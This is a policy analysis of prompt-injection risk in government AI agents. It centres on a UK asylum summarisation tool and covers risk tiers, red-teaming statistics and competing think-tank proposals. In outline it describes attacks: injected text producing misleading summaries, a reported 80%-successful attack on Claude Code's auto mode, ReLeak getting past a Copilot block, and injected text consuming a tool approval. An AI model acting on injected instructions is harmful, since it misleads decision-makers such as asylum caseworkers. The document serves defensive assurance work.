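Suppose the Home Office wrote a short assurance case for its asylum summarisation tool. The main claim might be that caseworkers who use a summary for an overview and then read the transcript make no more wrong decisions than caseworkers without a summary. Four smaller claims could support it.

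| Claim | Argument | Evidence so far | Weakness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants can't easily put instructions into the input | Officials write the transcript from speech | The interview procedure | Written corrections could carry instructions |
| The summary contains every important fact | Specialists check summaries | They removed 9% in the pilot, and 45 of 203 failed later checks | These checks looked for ordinary errors |
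| Caseworkers notice a bad summary | They must read all the evidence | A minister's statement to Parliament | An attacker can choose the omission that is hardest to notice |
| The tool can't change a case or send data out | It only produces a summary | The tool's design | None, if the design works as described |

The last claim is the strongest because it would hold even if injected text took over the model, but it doesn't address a summary that leaves out a claimant's account of torture. The third claim has to make up for any failure of the second, yet it is the weakest of the four because its only evidence is a rule about what caseworkers should do. Norris also told Parliament that quality checks cover whether all of a claimant's supporting documents have been considered, but a decision could mention every document and still follow the emphasis of a false summary.

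The pilot doesn't fill this gap. The Home Office's six evaluation questions covered productivity, decision quality, unintended consequences, usefulness, users' opinions and cost, but not deliberate manipulation. Kapusta and colleagues describe how such a gap can survive several reviews. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, a safety board checks the machinery, and both approve the system without trying to mislead it.

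### Eight possible requirements

Many of the proposals for closing gaps like this appear in four documents from 2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, sent NIST a comment in March, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In May the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, published a brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*. The other two are the AI Now Institute's account of the Friendly Fire experiment and the Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents.

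None of them sets out a complete regime. The table separates what others have proposed from what is only inferred from the attacks and tests.

| Requirement | Published source | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| List every untrusted input | FDD wants a list of each system's components | The list should cover the texts a system reads and who can write them |
| Set a risk tier | Crovitz and colleagues want separate guidance for high and low stakes | Three questions should set the tier |
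| Independent, adaptive red-teaming | FDD wants security tests to cover injection | Testers should know the defence and revise their attacks |
| Retest after each model update | FDD, Kapusta and colleagues | Suppliers should give notice of updates |
| Keep logs, including the original input | Crovitz and colleagues, Frontier Model Forum | Logs should hold the original file as well as the extracted text |
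| Report incidents across agencies | FDD | Reports should include failed attempts |
| Be able to work without the AI | CISA and its partners, for infrastructure | Offices should rehearse it too |
| Refuse some uses | AI Now Institute | The tier should help decide which |

For the asylum tool, the list of inputs would include claimants' corrections and the interpreter's wording. Such lists should also include old files, documents that officials wrote from outside sources, and any add-ons an agent uses. The security firm Koi, cited by FDD, found 824 harmful add-ons among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a marketplace for agents' skills.

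The tier could depend on three yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes.

| Use | Can outsiders write any input? | Can it act or steer a decision? | Is the result hard to undo? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a ministry's leave rules | No | No | No | 0 |
| Booking consular interviews from emails | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Searching official country notes for asylum decisions | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
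| Summarising asylum interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Summarising foreign media for intelligence assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Changing pump settings after reading suppliers' emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A system with zero or one point would need little beyond the list of inputs and ordinary security. A system with two points would also need red-teaming, full logs and a rehearsed fallback. With three points, it would also need a check that injected text can't influence, and the agency would refuse the use if it couldn't provide one. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript would qualify. For the pump, the check could be conventional software with its own sensors. The scores are crude because they measure exposure to injection but not how bad the result would be.

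Published scores can't replace an agency's own red-teaming. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that studies of injection use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. Testers need to attack the agency's actual system and try to cause the harm it fears, such as a summary that omits an arrest. They should also be independent. Officials interviewed for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) said that suppliers who vouch for their own products' safety are marking their own homework. FDD would add bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws.

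Changing the model can invalidate earlier test results, as when StateChat switched from Claude to GPT-4.1. FDD wants tests repeated after significant updates to the model or changes to its configuration. An agency can do this only if it knows about the update, so its contract should require notice and let it keep using the old version until the tests are finished.

Crovitz and colleagues want a tamper-resistant log of everything an agent does, including the tools it uses, the data it opens and the messages it sends. They would also keep transcripts of the model's reasoning. But a log of actions would record almost nothing about a tool that only writes summaries. To investigate a false summary, the agency would need the original file, the extracted text, the full prompt, the model's version and the summary the officer saw. Without the original file, investigators couldn't tell whether the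 officer could have seen the injected sentence. These logs would hold some of the most sensitive data in government, and any AI tool that searched them would read the injected text again.

FDD wants CISA to launch an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for incident reports, an idea in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. Reports would cover an attack's consequences as well as its technical signs. Including failed attempts would help because text that fails against one ministry's model may work against another's.

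The asylum pilot's fallback was to send a case through the ordinary process when specialists rejected its summary. That happened in too few cases to show whether the office could cope if it had to switch the tool off entirely. The office could rehearse this by switching the tool off for a few days and measuring the backlog.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose independent testers make 300 attempts against the asylum tool and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

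The general shortcut is the *rule of three*. After *n* independent trials without a success,

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Trials with no success | Upper bound | Successes this would allow in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
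| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single success in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

By the same rule, a small pilot can establish little about rare errors. Caseworkers in the asylum pilot logged 334 cases in the group that used the tool. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and attributed no faults to the tool. Even if they had checked all 334 and found none, the true rate of such faults could have been as high as 0.9%, or 90 in every 10,000 decisions.

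The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers might reach 300 by trying ten scenarios 30 times each. If repeated attempts at a scenario tend to have the same result, the testers learn little more than they would from ten trials. The upper bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, however many trials they run. A hostile intelligence service would look for an attack they had missed. Anthropic recorded no successes in 720 attempts against Claude Code's auto mode, which would give an upper bound of about 0.4% if the attempts had been independent trials on one system. Rehberger reported 80% success with an attack designed around auto mode, and the two results can both be right because the attacks were different.

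Mathematical analysis can have the same limitation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal verdicts on a set of small example systems, but each unqualified verdict of "secure" covers only the attack in its own example.

### How much weight design should carry

An agency can plan for an adversary outside the tested range by assuming every attack succeeds and asking what would happen. If injected text fully controlled the consular booking agent, some applicants would get unwanted appointments, but staff could correct them, so the agency could accept that risk whatever the model's test score. An attacker who controlled the pump assistant through injected text could cause unacceptable results, and no test score is strong enough evidence that a capable attacker would fail.

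Where a state might attack, the safety argument should rest almost entirely on limits that still hold after the model has failed. Test scores can count for more when the likely attackers are ordinary applicants, whose known attempts are crude and resemble what testers already try. The scores also help agencies choose between models and notice when an update has made one worse. Tests can prove danger much more easily than safety, since one successful attack disproves a claim that a system can't be hijacked.

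Design limits also need evidence that they work, since the ReLeak attack got past a documented block in Copilot. But engineers can inspect and test a permission or a network rule directly, which they can't do with a model's tendency to resist persuasion. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes designs an agency could choose from and applies them to ten example systems.

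Small differences in how a limit is defined can decide whether it works. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which a user approves a single use of a tool that sends messages. Injected text can make the agent use up that approval before it sends the user's reply. If the user approves the exact message instead, the reply goes out and the attack fails.

No design limit can guarantee that the asylum tool's summaries are true. If the model's resistance to prompt injection can't support the main claim either, that claim depends on caseworkers reading the transcript. The Home Office would have to show that they do, and count as a benefit only the time the tool still saves when they read it.

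### Four positions

FDD comes closest to this reasoning. It says that most failures of agents are "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. FDD gives no count to support this claim, but the pump and procurement examples fit it. It recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts with the outcomes an organisation can't permit, maps the ways they could happen and removes those paths from the design. FDD accepts that the method works best for clearly defined scenarios and recommends monitoring and human oversight for the rest. Misleading intelligence summaries are hard to prevent this way, because the tool that writes them is meant to influence what analysts believe.

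Crovitz and colleagues at AFPI worry that agencies are adopting AI agents too slowly. They cite a statement by CAISI, NIST's AI centre, that security concerns "hinder adoption today". They argue that clear standards would give officials the confidence to adopt agents, and that low-stakes users could skip precautions that only a national security agency needs. Their brief also asks Congress to set up a Pentagon programme for securing agents.

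This argument is persuasive for low-stakes uses, where an agency may be delaying only because nobody has told it what is good enough. For high-stakes uses, an honest standard might show that no current agent is good enough, which would slow adoption. Intelligence work is a hard case. The brief predicts that intelligence teams will benefit from agents with access to both classified information and internet data, but warns that such access could let an attacker extract secrets.

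The AI Now Institute wants governments to reconsider whether to use agents in national security and critical infrastructure at all. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It would also rule out an agent whose output informs security or safety-critical decisions, even if the agent can't act. It argues that developers can't fix the flaw inside the model and that people under time pressure can't supervise agents meaningfully.

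That last rule addresses the risk of misleading advice, which limits on an agent's tools don't. But the institute drew a much broader conclusion from an experiment on coding agents that could run commands. An intelligence analyst who compares each summary with the original has a protection that the experiment didn't test. Refusal also carries risks, since staff without an official tool may use a consumer one.

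The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest AI developers, divides responsibility for dealing with prompt injection among several parties, because each controls different parts of the system. OpenAI, for example, can retrain a model but can't decide which case files the Home Office connects to it. Developers should defend their models against injection and anticipate how customers will use them. Deployers should isolate agents, restrict their access, monitor them and keep logs where appropriate. Tool suppliers also have a role, and users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant it.

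Such a division can leave nobody responsible for the main claim. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the Home Office developed the asylum tools with the company Methods Analytics and that they run on OpenAI's models. All three organisations could do their parts properly and false summaries could still mislead caseworkers. The agency that makes the decisions should therefore be responsible for the whole assurance case, including the parts that rest on its suppliers' evidence.

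### Who would pay for the tests and run them

CAISI is the obvious body to test agents for American agencies. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including part of a loan, and needs $84 million a year to do all the work the AI Action Plan assigns to it, most of which has nothing to do with prompt injection. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, as FedScoop reports in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Recruitment is also a problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that people with the skills to test AI can easily earn more in the private sector.

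FDD's plan is the most exposed to this shortage because it calls for a national testing service and new tests after every significant update. AFPI would add guidance, free security tools and about $50 million a year for research, which may help later but doesn't supply testers now. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibilities among the parties involved and leaves testing to them. That suits a large developer better than a small agency, and the forum admits that many problems in agent security still lack standard tests. AI Now's approach needs the fewest testers, but the public would have to accept slower work.

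Tiering would let agencies reserve scarce experts for systems with three points. A central laboratory could also test a shared model once, leaving each agency to test its own documents and tools. Karner and colleagues warn that such a laboratory could become a bottleneck, and that testing a model in isolation can miss risks that appear only when an agency connects it to other systems.

### Testing classified systems

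CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test models in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models, including some that developers had not released. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. These tests may reveal little about a finished intelligence tool, which has its own instructions, filters and documents. IFP says nobody has the resources to investigate exploitable weaknesses in AI already running on classified networks.

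Drawing on 15 interviews and published documents, Karner and colleagues found that British national security bodies do most of this work themselves. Police organisations can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they keep returning to the same few vetted companies. One official suggested that government set the thresholds, contractors test against them, and government validate the results itself or through another tester.

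Secrecy affects the four positions differently. FDD's proposed partners, the Energy Department's national laboratories, already do classified nuclear work. AFPI's guidance on restricting access could be public without helping attackers much, because they can't abuse permissions a system doesn't have. AI Now's rule would be simple to audit, because an inspector would only need to know what an agent reads, what it can do and who uses its output. The Frontier Model Forum's division of work is the hardest to reconcile with secrecy, because a developer that can't see classified prompts or logs can't learn from attacks, so the agency would have to take over much of the developer's work.

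Splitting the testing into two stages could ease the shortage of people with security clearances. Researchers without clearance could first develop attacks on a commercial copy of the model, using invented documents, much as a hostile intelligence service would. Cleared testers from another agency could then run the attacks on the real system and report to an inspector general or an oversight committee. The public could learn how many systems failed without seeing details of the failures. This proposal is an inference from how attackers practise, and the testing would miss weaknesses that appear only with the agency's real files.

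### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many of these requirements depend on suppliers' cooperation. An agency needs its supplier to announce updates, keep an old version running and disclose what the product contains. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that standard defence contracts don't secure the data rights and continuity that AI systems need, or the assurance they need throughout their life.

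FDD would require a list of components with every purchase, and AFPI would use Pentagon contracts to enforce standards against tampering with models during training. Both ideas work only if the government will reject suppliers that refuse to comply, which is difficult when there are few alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum's approach relies on the same suppliers to do their share of the work, while AI Now's would reduce the government's dependence on them by having it buy fewer agents.

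Agencies that negotiated together would have more influence than each has alone. Rehearsing a fallback would also help, because an office that has recently worked without the tool can keep working if it turns down a bad contract.
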